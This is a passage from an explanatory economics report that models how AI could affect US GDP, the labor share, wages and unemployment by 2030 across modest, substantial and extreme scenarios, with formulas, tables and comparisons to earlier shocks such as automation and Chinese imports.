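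Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will impose a hard limit anytime soon. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which it reaches the earth as sunlight. These figures are good reason to doubt that growth must soon stop for lack of energy, but they don't show that a company can get a power plant built by 2029. Korinek and Suh expect the short-term bottleneck to be chips and the equipment for making them, whose supply takes time to expand.

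Regulation could slow AI even where the technology works. *On Not Feeling the AGI* criticizes *GATE* for leaving out legal and social barriers, since these largely determine what will happen if AI doesn't take off. The extreme case allows for these barriers by assuming that people still do 40 percent of the work within AI's reach without using it. A society could also permanently reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that enough such jobs would keep wages rising. But a government that limited automation to maximize wage growth would eventually give up almost all the output that full automation could provide.

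Millions of virtual researchers would be of little use if each experiment depended on the result of the previous one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this could slow self-improvement even after AI can do all AI research. The usual test is whether algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, but passing it doesn't establish that a vastly larger workforce could divide up the work. Trammell and Korinek respond that AI may be easier to coordinate than people. A company could run many copies of its best model, or combine its computing power in one larger system. They also say that AI may need information that only real economic activity generates, a limit that more computing power wouldn't remove.

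### Evidence from the AI laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI speeds up parts of this work much more than the whole. Naam, for example, found models far less capable on the laboratories' own research tasks than on benchmarks.

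Programming is a large part of AI research, and Demirer and colleagues found that AI has raised the amount of code much more than the number of software releases. Research also has steps that AI doesn't yet speed up, such as choosing a question or waiting for a training run. If AI made half of a project ten times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go only 1.8 times as fast.

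Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a June 2026 proposal by Denain, Kwon and Ho for a new way to track the automation of AI research, named after the federal database of job tasks. A task-by-task record could show whether AI is starting to automate the steps that now hold research back, which can't be seen from the number of lines of code a laboratory writes with AI.

Faster AI research also wouldn't raise GDP directly. It would extend AI's reach and increase the gain per task, but use would still depend on firms, customers and regulators. If AI achieved the extreme case's reach and gain per task by 2030 but use rose only to the modest case's 20 percent, AI would do 10 percent of all work, less than in the substantial case. TFP would be about 4 percent above the no-AI path instead of 13.

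## Dividing the gains between capital and workers

In the extreme case, AI raises GDP by 32 percent but the average wage by only 9.7 percent. If the economy found it harder to add capital, the same AI would still raise GDP by 21 percent, but the average wage would end up 9.2 percent lower than without AI. Wages can go either way because they depend on both the size of the economy and the part of it that workers receive:

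average wage = output per worker × labor share

In the substantial case, output per employed worker ends up 9.2 percent above the no-AI path, but the labor share falls from 60 percent to 56.1 percent. The average wage is therefore 2.1 percent higher than it would have been without AI (1.092 × 56.1 / 60 = 1.021).

### From payroll to capital

Suppose a company pays lawyers $100 to review contracts, and AI takes over the work. The whole $100 leaves the payroll, even if AI is only slightly cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of each review by 36 percent, as in the substantial case, the company orders about 25 percent more reviews and spends about $80 on them. That money goes to the owners of the chips, data centers and software that do the work. The company spends the other $20 on other tasks, many of which people still do.

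When many companies make this switch, demand for capital rises. If investors supply more capital at the old price, workers eventually get the whole productivity gain, because competition lowers prices and so their pay buys more. If capital is scarce, its rental price rises. Every business then pays more for equipment, including businesses that don't use AI, and the owners of capital keep part of the gain.

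Korinek and colleagues combine these effects in an exact formula:

capital share = [0.4 + 0.6 × ψmd × (e^(−(1 − σ)a) − ρ)] × e^((1 − σ)x)

Here x is the rise in the log of the rental price of capital, and the other letters mean the same as in the GDP formula. The labor share is whatever remains. The table shows the change in the labor share by 2030, split by the formula into three channels, in percentage points.

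| Channel | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work moved to capital, less new tasks | −0.6 | −4.1 | −16.2 |
| Lower spending on automated tasks | +0.2 | +1.1 | +5.3 |
| More expensive capital | −0.2 | −0.9 | −3.9 |
| Labor share in 2030 (from 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Most of the change comes from the first channel. In the extreme case, AI automates 27 percent of the work people used to do and creates no new tasks for them, which lowers workers' share of income by 0.6 × 27, or 16.2 percentage points. The second channel raises their share because spending shifts toward the work people still do. The third lowers it because companies can't easily do without capital when its price rises, so they spend more of their budgets on it.

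Total income from capital ends up 3 percent above the no-AI path in the modest case, 19 percent in the substantial case and 81 percent in the extreme case.

### How the supply of capital changes wages

A productivity gain has to show up in wages or in the price of capital. For small changes,

0.6 × rise in the average wage + 0.4 × rise in the rental price ≈ TFP gain

The TFP gain in the substantial case is about 0.032. If the rental price of capital stayed the same, the average wage would rise by 0.032 / 0.6 = 0.054, or about 5.5 percent. But the rental price rises by about 4.5 percent. This takes up 0.018 of the gain and leaves 0.014, so the average wage rises by 0.014 / 0.6, or a little over 2 percent. Each additional 1 percent rise in the rental price lowers the average wage by two thirds of a percent.

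The rental price depends on the capital supply elasticity, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when its rental price rises by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues use 3 and test three other values:

| Elasticity | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme | Labor share, extreme | Return on capital, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6% | −9.2% | 41.2% | 10.3% |
| 3 | +2.1% | +9.7% | 45.2% | 8.3% |
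| 6 | +3.7% | +18.3% | 46.9% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% | 49.1% | 6.5% |

The wage columns are relative to the no-AI path, and the return is per year after depreciation. The assumptions about AI are the same in every row. In the extreme case, moving from a capital supply elasticity of 1 to unlimited supply raises the average wage by almost 40 points but the labor share by only 8. Even with unlimited capital, workers' share of income falls by 11 points while their average wage rises 30 percent, so a forecast of the labor share is a poor guide to wages.

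*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) explains why the supply of capital might stay limited even in the long run. Heirs spend fortunes, businesses fail, and many people start out with nothing but their wages, so households build up more wealth relative to their income only if the return on wealth is higher. Textbook models often leave this out by treating households as one family that lives forever and keeps saving until the return falls back to its old level.

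Moll and colleagues apply this idea to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980, assuming that it cut the cost of the affected tasks by 30 percent. In their simulation, TFP rises 2.5 percent and output 11 percent, but the average wage is 3 percent lower in 2020 and still 1 percent lower in the long run. With unlimited capital, the average wage would have ended up higher.

Their model implies an elasticity of about 6. Korinek and colleagues halve it to 3 because the model economy takes decades to adjust, but the amount of construction in the extreme case suggests that even 3 may be too high for 2030. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) instead assumes that companies can rent any amount of capital at a fixed world price. This suits a small country better than the United States, whose demand is large enough to raise the world price. *Simulating a Post-Automation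 Economy* (2026) sets the elasticity for AI at only 0.5, based on studies of how much investment falls when capital becomes more expensive. But those studies measure demand for capital, so they are weak evidence about its supply.

### So-so automation

Wages are most likely to fall when AI replaces many workers but saves little money. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call such inventions "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. It has replaced many human agents, but the service is often poor, so the productivity gain was probably small. A technology that saves more money does less harm to wages because the savings create more demand for the work that people still do.

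Korinek and colleagues give an approximate formula for the elasticity at which AI's effect on the average wage changes sign:

threshold ≈ [0.4 − σ + ψ × ((1 − ρ) / a − (1 − σ))] / 0.6

If the actual elasticity is below the threshold, AI lowers the average wage. The ratio (1 − ρ) / a compares the work people lose with the saving on each task, so a smaller saving raises the threshold. Here it is for the substantial case with different gains per task:

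| Gain per task | Fall in cost | Threshold elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (substantial case) | 36% | 1.3 |
| 0.22 (customer service study) | 20% | 3.5 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 8.6 |

The gain from the customer service study is enough to put the threshold above the model's elasticity of 3. Solving the model's exact equations with this gain puts the average wage about half a percent below the no-AI path. Whether the average worker gains or loses could therefore depend on how large the savings on tasks are. The evidence for large savings is weak, though this matters little for GDP.

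The threshold formula is unreliable for large changes. In the extreme case, the exact calculation gives a 9.2 percent fall in wages at an elasticity of 1, whereas the formula gives a threshold slightly below 1, which would imply almost no change in wages.

Automation can be "so-so" even when it produces substantial savings. The footnote scenario combines the AI of the substantial case with the disruption of the extreme case. In this scenario, workers' total income falls because AI does nine tenths of its work alone, no new tasks appear and capital is scarce.

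The saving is also larger when automation replaces a well-paid worker rather than a badly paid one with the same output. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation appears to have harmed workers less in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where aging populations make production workers scarce, than in the United States.

### The automation share and new tasks

In the substantial case, if AI helped workers but never replaced them, the average wage would be about 4 percent above the no-AI path instead of 2.1 percent. The labor share would stay at almost 60 percent. Companies would need less additional capital, so its price would rise less.

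The automation shares of 50, 75 and 90 percent are rough guesses about the whole economy. The first two are based on how people use Claude today, and the third describes a future in which AI agents normally work alone. Usage data may overstate how much paid work AI has taken over from people, because a conversation in which someone hands a task to Claude counts as automation even if the person then checks and corrects the result.

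The new-task ratio measures how much new tasks offset automation. Historical evidence for it comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo, who studied how the labor share changed within American industries. They removed the part of each change that wages and the price of capital could explain, then attributed any remaining fall to automation and any remaining rise to new tasks.

| Period | Loss of labor demand from automation, per year | Gain from new tasks, per year | New-task ratio |
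|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | 0.48% | 0.47% | 1.0 |
| 1987–2017 | 0.70% | 0.35% | 0.5 |

A later study by the same two economists had similar findings. In industries that adopted automation, new opportunities equaled 19 percent of jobs and losses 17 percent between 1947 and 1987, according to Robohub's *study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*. From 1987 to 2016, new opportunities equaled 10 percent and losses 16 percent.

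Acemoglu and Restrepo's method doesn't count new tasks directly. If a few large companies raised their prices and profits, their industry's labor share would fall, and the method would record that as automation. When an industry automates old tasks and creates new ones at the same time, the method also misses much of both changes.

The modest case uses the recent ratio of 0.5, the substantial case uses 0.25 and the extreme case uses zero. None uses the postwar ratio of 1. If the substantial case did, the model's equations would give a labor share of about 61 percent, which is higher than today's, and an average wage about 5 percent above the no-AI path. In the extreme case, a ratio of 0.5 would leave the labor share at about 55 percent instead of 45. Around two thirds of the fall in the labor share in the extreme case therefore depends on the assumption that AI creates no new work for people.

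Adding more new tasks lowers GDP in the model. With a ratio of 1, GDP in the substantial case would be only about 3 percent above the no-AI path, because less work would move to capital. That estimate is probably too low. Korinek and colleagues assume that a new task costs as much as existing work and adds no value of its own, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that new tasks raise productivity because people are good at them.

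New tasks may also arrive too slowly to help by 2030. When machines took over much of American farm work in the 19th century, factories eventually created many new jobs, and the labor share in industry rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent in 1890. In the scenarios, new tasks have less than four years to appear, and the model assumes that companies fill them immediately.

### Office workers and everyone else

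The average wage hides a large difference between the cognitive occupations and all others:

| Wage in 2030, relative to the no-AI path | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| All other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Average | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |

In the model, AI doesn't make plumbers more productive, but it raises demand for plumbing. Anthropic gives the example of construction, where more projects can go ahead if AI speeds up designs and permits, and each project needs builders. In the extreme case, GDP is 32 percent higher, but employment outside the cognitive occupations is only about 15 percent higher because office workers have trouble moving into these jobs. Employers compete for the available workers, and wages in these jobs rise by a third.

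In the extreme case, inflation-adjusted wages in cognitive occupations are slightly lower in 2030 than in mid-2026. If employers cut pay more slowly, wages would fall less but unemployment would be higher. Total pay in these occupations falls 31 percent because wages are lower and there are far fewer jobs. The 9.7 percent rise in the average wage applies only to people who still have work.

These figures also leave out differences within each group. In the model, everyone in a group earns the same wage, so a laid-off accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns as much as an experienced one. Korinek and colleagues cite past studies in which displaced workers who found new jobs took pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent, with the losses concentrated among those who changed occupation. They also cite research by Autor and Thompson on how pay depends on which tasks disappear. If AI takes over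 the routine parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise and can pay better. If it takes over the expert parts, more people can do the job and its pay falls.

### What the wage results leave out

The model has only one kind of capital, so a shortage of AI chips also raises the rental price of trucks and ovens. If computing equipment had a separate market, a shortage might raise the cost of AI without making a builder's tools more expensive, and wages outside the cognitive occupations could then be higher. The model also leaves out improvements in machines that were already doing work before 2024. Because tasks are complements, cheaper machines would take up a smaller share of spending, which would help sustain the labor share.

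A more serious omission is the link between growth and interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so investors have to offer them a higher return. The growth formula that Korinek and Suh use can be rearranged to show this:

return on capital = discount rate + η × growth of consumption

With Korinek and colleagues' value of 2 for η, a lasting increase in growth of 2 percentage points a year would raise the return on capital by 4 points. In their extreme case, growth rises by more than 13 points in the final year, but the return rises by only 1.8 points. A brief boom would affect the return less than lasting growth would, but they acknowledge that the link between growth and the return could raise the return substantially, and they plan to add it to a later version. A higher return would leave less of the gain for wages.

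The 33.6 percent raise also depends on there being no robots to do physical work, and the higher wage would encourage companies to look for ways to automate that work. In the extreme case, the cost of labor outside the cognitive occupations rises by about 34 percent and the cost of capital by about 16 percent, so replacing a kitchen worker with a machine becomes more attractive even if machines don't improve. Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages can eventually make full automation profitable without any sudden technical breakthrough. The effect may be small by 2030, because companies would still have to design, build and install the machines.

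### Rival views of the labor share

Some economists expect the labor share to fall less, or don't see a fall as bad news. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds that the share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear or about 60 percent if new tasks fully offset automation. This range is close to the one across Korinek and colleagues' cases and depends on the same uncertain ratio.

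*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI lowers the labor share only if AI and workers are substitutes, meaning that companies readily switch from one to the other. If they are complements, the labor share rises. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead find that automation always lowers the labor share of the industry that adopts it. The results differ because the first paper treats AI as a growing supply of one input, while Acemoglu and Restrepo model machines as taking over tasks that only people could do before. Acemoglu and Restrepo's description better fits AI that replaces office workers.

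Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labor share is more likely to raise wages than lower them. They show that for any amount of capital per hour of work, some labor share gives the highest wage. If the actual share is above that level, more automation raises output by enough to make up for workers' smaller share of it. They estimate that the labor share is above that level in all 12 rich countries they studied, and that its decline contributed about 16 percent of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

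Autor and Kausik estimate that US wages rise 2.4 percent when the labor share falls 1 percent. In the substantial case the share falls 6.5 percent, which would imply a wage gain of about 16 percent instead of 2.1 percent. But their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so the result depends on the unit of measurement. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would make the US logarithm negative and change the sign of the formula's main term. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. They would expect wages to fall if the labor share fell because companies gained market power.

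If AI and robots could do all work, Trammell and Korinek expect the labor share to fall toward zero under almost any standard assumptions. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the same conclusion and finds that wages would settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Workers could still earn a good income in either case, because even a tiny share of an enormous economy can be a large amount. Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending on horses never approached zero after motor vehicles replaced them, although horses now do a much smaller share of the work.

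Wages could still fall if robots drew investment away from the equipment workers use. A company might buy self-driving trucks instead of new trucks for its drivers, who would then produce less with their old trucks. Trammell and Korinek call this "labor-depleting" technology. In their example, wages rise only if the technology that workers use improves fast enough to make up for the equipment they lose.

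## Estimating unemployment among displaced workers

AI can eliminate jobs without raising unemployment if the people who lose them quickly find other work. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the rise in unemployment is the number of workers displaced from cognitive occupations minus the number hired into other occupations. In Anthropic's figures, which match the substantial case, 2.5 percent of all workers have been displaced from cognitive occupations by 2030 and 1.8 percent have been hired into other occupations, leaving 0.7 percent who still need to move. Adding that 0.7 percent to the normal unemployment rate of 3.8 percent gives 4.5 percent, close to the published 4.6 percent.

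In the extreme case, the published results imply that about 13 percent of the labor force leaves cognitive occupations and less than 5 percent of the labor force moves into other occupations. The remaining 8 percent become unemployed, which raises the unemployment rate to 11.9 percent.

### Quits, layoffs and pay

The calculation starts with how many people employers would want in each group if workers could move freely. Employment outside the cognitive occupations would grow by roughly

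(1 − ρ)ψmd + (1 − σ)(1 − ψ)mda

where the letters mean the same as in the GDP formula. The first part is the work that moves to capital, less new tasks. The second part comes from workers who use AI as a helper. They need less time for each task, and demand for the cheaper work grows only enough to use up half the time saved.

In the substantial case, the two parts, 0.0675 and 0.0068, add up to about 7.4 percent. The other occupations employ 0.6 times as many people as the cognitive ones, so cognitive employment would fall by 0.6 × 7.4, or about 4.5 percent. The exact formula gives 4.8 percent in the substantial case and 23 percent in the extreme case.

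Employers can sometimes shrink their workforce without layoffs by not replacing workers who quit. In a normal month, 0.63 percent of cognitive workers quit. In the substantial case, employers' demand for cognitive workers falls by about 2 percent in the final year, or less than 0.2 percent a month, so the model's formulas imply no layoffs. Unemployment still rises because each position left empty means one fewer opening for job seekers.

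In the extreme case, the number falls by more than 1 percent a month in the final year. Employers then stop hiring for cognitive jobs and lay people off. Workers who see few openings are also less likely to quit, which leads to more layoffs.

Lower pay would save some of these jobs, but pay adjusts slowly. The model assumes that pay for cognitive work moves halfway each year toward the level at which employers would keep everyone.

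### The search discount

Employers in the growing occupations also take time to adjust. Each month, they post openings for a tenth of the additional workers they need in the modest case, a quarter in the substantial case and half in the extreme case. These speeds are assumptions. The number of people hired then depends on how many are searching and how many openings there are:

hires = 0.76 × searchers × openings / (searchers^1.27 + openings^1.27)^(1/1.27)

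If 100 people are searching for work, 44 find it within a month when there are 100 openings, and 73 do when there are 1,000. The share who find work in a month never exceeds 76 percent, however many openings there are.

An unemployed person counts as one searcher in their own group but only as a fraction of a searcher, called the search discount, in the other group. At the normal value of 0.17, a former office worker looking for work outside the cognitive occupations is 17 percent as likely to find it as someone whose previous job was also outside them.

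Korinek and colleagues calculate the normal value from US survey data for 2010–19, using the replication files of Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers (2023), in *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation Over the Business Cycle*. They first remove cases in which a coding error made someone appear to change occupation. Among unemployed cognitive workers who found a job, 19 percent took one outside the cognitive occupations. Among unemployed people from other occupations, 11 percent of those who found a job moved into cognitive work. The odds of switching depend on the discount and on which group is easier to get hired in:

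19/81 = discount × (other hiring rate / cognitive hiring rate)

11/89 = discount × (cognitive hiring rate / other hiring rate)

Multiplying the two equations cancels the hiring rates and leaves the square of the discount:

discount = √(0.235 × 0.124) = 0.17

The United States had no recession in those years. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers link occupational switching to the business cycle, so the value could differ in a downturn.

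The discount is 0.17 in the modest case, 0.08 in the substantial case and 0.04 in the extreme case. Korinek and colleagues give two reasons for the lower values. First, among unemployed managers and professionals who find work, only 10 percent take jobs outside the cognitive occupations, compared with 28 percent among sales and office workers. A discount fitted to managers and professionals alone would be about 0.09. Second, switching occupations should get harder when many people try at once.

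Both reasons support a value below 0.17 but don't establish how far below. Managers may rarely switch because they can find other management jobs, and they might switch more readily if those jobs disappeared. Frequent switching isn't always a sign of good prospects. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, identify 6.1 million workers who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, most of them in clerical and administrative work. The hiring formula already lowers each person's chances when many people compete for few openings, so lowering the discount to account for crowding may count it twice. AI hasn't yet displaced enough people to test either 0.08 or 0.04.

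The discount matters little while cognitive employers keep hiring. In the model's normal labor market, a discount of zero would lengthen the average cognitive worker's search only from about 4.7 months to 5.6, because most find another cognitive job. But once cognitive hiring stops, as it does in the extreme case, displaced workers can only look for other kinds of work. Their chance of finding a job is at most 0.04 × 0.76, or 3 percent a month, compared with 22 percent for unemployed workers in normal times. With the normal discount, the limit would be 13 percent.

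This also affects how the model represents public opinion. The median respondent in the survey of US adults expected a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues convert this answer into a discount of 0.064. If the new job had to be outside cognitive work, a discount that low would imply an average search of at least 20 months, so the conversion may make the public look more pessimistic than it is.

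### Unemployment in the three cases

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Overall unemployment in the extreme case is higher than the annual peaks of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis and about 8 percent in 2020. The monthly rate briefly reached almost 15 percent in April 2020, but most of the unemployed then were on temporary layoff, whereas in the extreme case the old jobs don't come back.

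Cognitive workers normally have lower unemployment than other workers. In the extreme case theirs is higher, because their rate rises to six times its normal level while the rate among other workers falls from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent.

Actual unemployment is already above the model's normal rate. It was 4.1 percent in August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *The Employment Situation* (2026). Adding the model's increases to that figure gives 4.2, 4.9 and 12.2 percent. These totals leave out any further job losses caused by unemployed people spending less.

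Goldman Sachs's forecast resembles the substantial case. The bank estimates that AI could displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers over a decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*), about the same pace as the substantial case's 2.5 percent in three and a half years. It expects unemployment to rise temporarily by half a percentage point (eWeek, *Goldman Sachs*), compared with 0.8 points in the substantial case. The extreme case, in which cognitive occupations release workers about five times as fast, is far more severe than Goldman's forecast.

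### Pay cuts or layoffs

How fast pay adjusts largely determines whether cognitive workers lose income or lose jobs. Korinek and colleagues rerun the extreme case with different speeds of pay adjustment. This table shows pay relative to the no-AI path and jobs relative to mid-2026.

| Share of pay gap left after a year | Cognitive pay | Cognitive jobs | Cognitive unemployment | Overall unemployment |
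|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully flexible) | −42.2% | −1.3% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 50% (extreme case) | −11.5% | −21.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| 75% | −2.9% | −25.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| 90% (very rigid) | +2.8% | −28.5% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

With fully flexible pay, employers keep nearly all cognitive workers, but only because their pay falls 42 percent. It falls that far because AI has taken over much of their work and they can't easily move to other jobs. With very rigid pay, almost a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed, while those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI.

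Cognitive workers' total pay (pay per worker times the number of jobs) falls by about 43 percent if wages are fully flexible, 31 percent in the extreme case and 27 percent if wages are very rigid. Pay cuts save jobs, but not enough to make up for the lower pay. GDP is lower when wages are rigid, though, because fewer people work. It ends up 29 percent above the no-AI path, compared with 37 percent when wages are flexible.

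The average wage counts only people with jobs. It is 1.6 percent above the no-AI path when pay is flexible and 11.9 percent above it when pay is very rigid, but unemployment is almost five times as high when pay is very rigid.

Evidence on how fast pay adjusts is mixed. Most employers reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it, which suggests about 90 percent of the gap would remain after a year, but pay for new hires is much more flexible. Korinek and colleagues choose 50 percent because resistance to pay cuts tends to weaken in large shocks. For example, cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, and inflation lowered real wages by several percent between 2021 and 2023.

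The choice gives a plausible fall in pay in the extreme case. Without AI, real pay would grow about 6 percent between mid-2026 and 2030. If inflation were 2 percent a year, pay 11.5 percent below that path would be about the same in dollars as in mid-2026. A long pay freeze would be enough to produce that fall, but much of it comes late, so some employers would probably have to cut pay. If wages were fully flexible, pay would have to fall by about a third in dollars, which is hard to imagine in under four years.

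The substantial case depends much less on this assumption. Even with very rigid pay, its overall unemployment rate is 5.2 percent instead of 4.6.

### Evidence from earlier job losses

Displaced workers have more trouble finding jobs than workers in the model's normal labor market. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers 3.3 million people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years. In January 2026, 66.1 percent had a job, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labor force. If they had lost their jobs at an even pace and found new ones at the normal rate of 22 percent a month, about 10 percent would still have been looking for their first new job. Some of the unemployed had probably found a job and lost it again, but the gap between 10 and 18.3 percent is large enough to suggest slower searches.

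If displaced workers had found jobs at a rate of 3 percent a month, the most the extreme case allows once cognitive hiring stops, about 60 percent would still have been looking. The extreme case assumes a much worse job market for displaced workers than the recent one. That is possible, because recently displaced workers could still look for jobs in their old occupations. The reemployment rate for displaced managers and professionals was 65.3 percent, about the same as for displaced production and transport workers.

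Goldman's study of technological change since 1980 has a closer comparison group. It followed more than 20,000 people and compared those who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking with other displaced workers. Lichtenberg reports that the first group took about a month longer to find a new job and that their pay fell by over 3 percent more. In a recession, the gap in search time widened by about three weeks.

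The one-month difference doesn't show whether the search discount is low, because in the model even a discount of zero adds only about a month to a search while cognitive employers are still hiring. The extreme case differs from earlier experience mainly because those employers stop hiring, and data from a period when they were still hiring can't show how people would manage once they stop.

Chinese import competition offers evidence on a larger shock. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed American workers from 2000 to 2019. The areas most exposed to Chinese imports lost factory jobs, but after 2010 they added more jobs in schools, health care, shops and restaurants than they had lost in factories. Few of those jobs went to former factory workers. For a given increase in exposure to imports, local employment outside manufacturing rose roughly ten times as much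 as the number of former factory workers moving into it. Young people starting their careers and immigrants taking their first American jobs filled most of the new positions.

Former factory workers also became less likely to take a job in another area. Their employment rate had mostly recovered by 2019, but more of them worked in low-paying industries. Job growth in construction or nursing may therefore do little for displaced office workers, which supports a low search discount.

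The same study also suggests how occupations could shrink with less unemployment. Manufacturing employment fell largely because fewer young people entered it, rather than because existing workers left. In the model, new workers keep joining each group in proportion to its size, even when cognitive jobs are disappearing. If students chose other careers, fewer people would compete for cognitive jobs. But those students would compete with displaced workers for jobs elsewhere, and a change that took two decades in manufacturing may not help much by 2030.

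Many people also change occupation without being unemployed in between. In the model, everyone who switches is unemployed first, so its estimated unemployment rate could be too high when change is gradual.

The model includes little about how much individual workers lose when they are displaced, as some of its outside reviewers pointed out. In the government survey, about 49 percent of displaced workers who found full-time work again earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. Over ten years, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, according to Lichtenberg. Losses were about half as large for young, college-educated and urban workers as for others displaced by technology.

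### Whether exposed occupations will shrink

Some reviewers doubted that AI would reduce employment in the occupations it affects. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper, people might buy so much more of it that law firms need more staff. This can't happen in any of the model's three cases, because tasks are complements, so demand for a task grows by less than its cost falls.

The model's exact formula shows what would have to change. Cognitive employment grows if

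ρψ + (1 − ψ) × e^((σ − 1)a) > 1

If AI only helped workers, an elasticity across tasks above 1 would be enough, and some published estimates are that high. But if AI does three quarters of its work alone, as in the substantial case, the elasticity would have to exceed about 3.6, or AI would have to create slightly more than one new task for every task it automated. The objection is therefore much stronger if AI mostly assists people than if it mostly replaces them.

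Recent employment data show the same division. Employment is rising in occupations where AI is more likely to help workers, according to Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt*. But the bank estimates a modest net loss of jobs, and one study described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* found larger job losses among young workers in more exposed occupations. The model has only one cognitive group, so it can't show some office occupations growing while others shrink. Workers who moved from the shrinking occupations to the growing ones would not need to become electricians or nurses, and unemployment would rise less.

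### People who stop looking

In the model, displaced workers keep looking until they find a job, but in practice many give up, retire or go back to school, and no longer count as unemployed. *The China Shock*, by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, reports that labor-force participation stayed low for years in the areas hit hardest by rising Chinese imports.

In the government's survey of displaced workers, 46 percent of those without a job had left the labor force. If the same share of the additional jobless people in the extreme case stopped looking for work, they would make up 3.7 percent of the original labor force, and the official unemployment rate would be about 8.5 percent instead of 11.9. That is only slightly above the 2020 average, even though as many people would be out of work as in the 11.9 percent case.

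## Adding failures of demand and finance

The extreme case combines unemployment of nearly 12 percent with growth of 15 percent a year, which is possible only if somebody buys what the machines produce. Korinek and colleagues, like most economists who model productivity, assume that the owners of capital spend or invest whatever workers no longer earn. Anthropic can therefore describe society in the fastest scenarios as "far wealthier". If owners did neither, companies would cut production, and GDP could fall below the no-AI path even though AI had enabled the economy to produce far more.

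Economists have argued about whether an economy can produce more than people will buy since the early 19th century, when David Ricardo and Thomas Malthus debated the question. AI adds a financial risk, that investors will spend too much on data centers and earn less than they expected.

### When displaced workers stop buying

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas starts with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When someone invents nets that fish by themselves, the fishermen switch to picking coconuts and still earn wages. When machines pick the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners want only 200 items a day, so machines that could produce 10,000 stand mostly idle.

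Imas turns this into a formula in which some spending doesn't depend on income and the rest is a share of income:

output = baseline spending / (1 − average share of income spent)

In the example, workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar and owners spend 20 cents. With a labor share of 60 percent, the average share spent is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. If baseline spending is 38, output is 38 / (1 − 0.62), or 100. If AI then cuts the labor share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent, the lower prices raise baseline spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. The average share spent falls to 0.235, and output falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

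The formula predicts falling output too easily because it has no investment, so any money that owners save is never spent. With baseline spending at 40, output would shrink as soon as the labor share fell below about 57 percent, and the substantial case ends at 56.1 percent. The actual US labor share fell by more than three points after 1980 while the economy kept growing.

Imas then adds investment, which starts at 15 percent of output. To keep output at 100 after the collapse in the labor share, investment would have to exceed 50 percent. If it stayed at 15 percent, output would fall to about 37. Normally interest rates would drop until companies wanted to borrow all the additional savings. This adjustment fails if rates can't fall far enough, or if companies don't expect customers for what the new machines would make.

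A lasting collapse would therefore occur only if most income went to people who spend little of it, investment did not take up their savings, and the government did not step in. Imas thinks this combination is unlikely, because people have kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel, and governments would probably act before GDP shrank. Weak demand is more likely to slow growth than to cause a lasting collapse.

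Imas's spending rates can also show how much of each scenario's additional output would need buyers other than consumers. The figures here are for 2030, as a percentage of GDP without AI. The last column shows the scenario from Korinek and colleagues' footnote.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Substantial AI, extreme disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional output | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 | 7.2 |
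| Workers' additional income | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −4.3 |
| Owners' additional income | 1.2 | 7.5 | 32.1 | 11.5 |
| Additional consumer spending | 0.6 | 2.2 | 6.7 | −1.6 |
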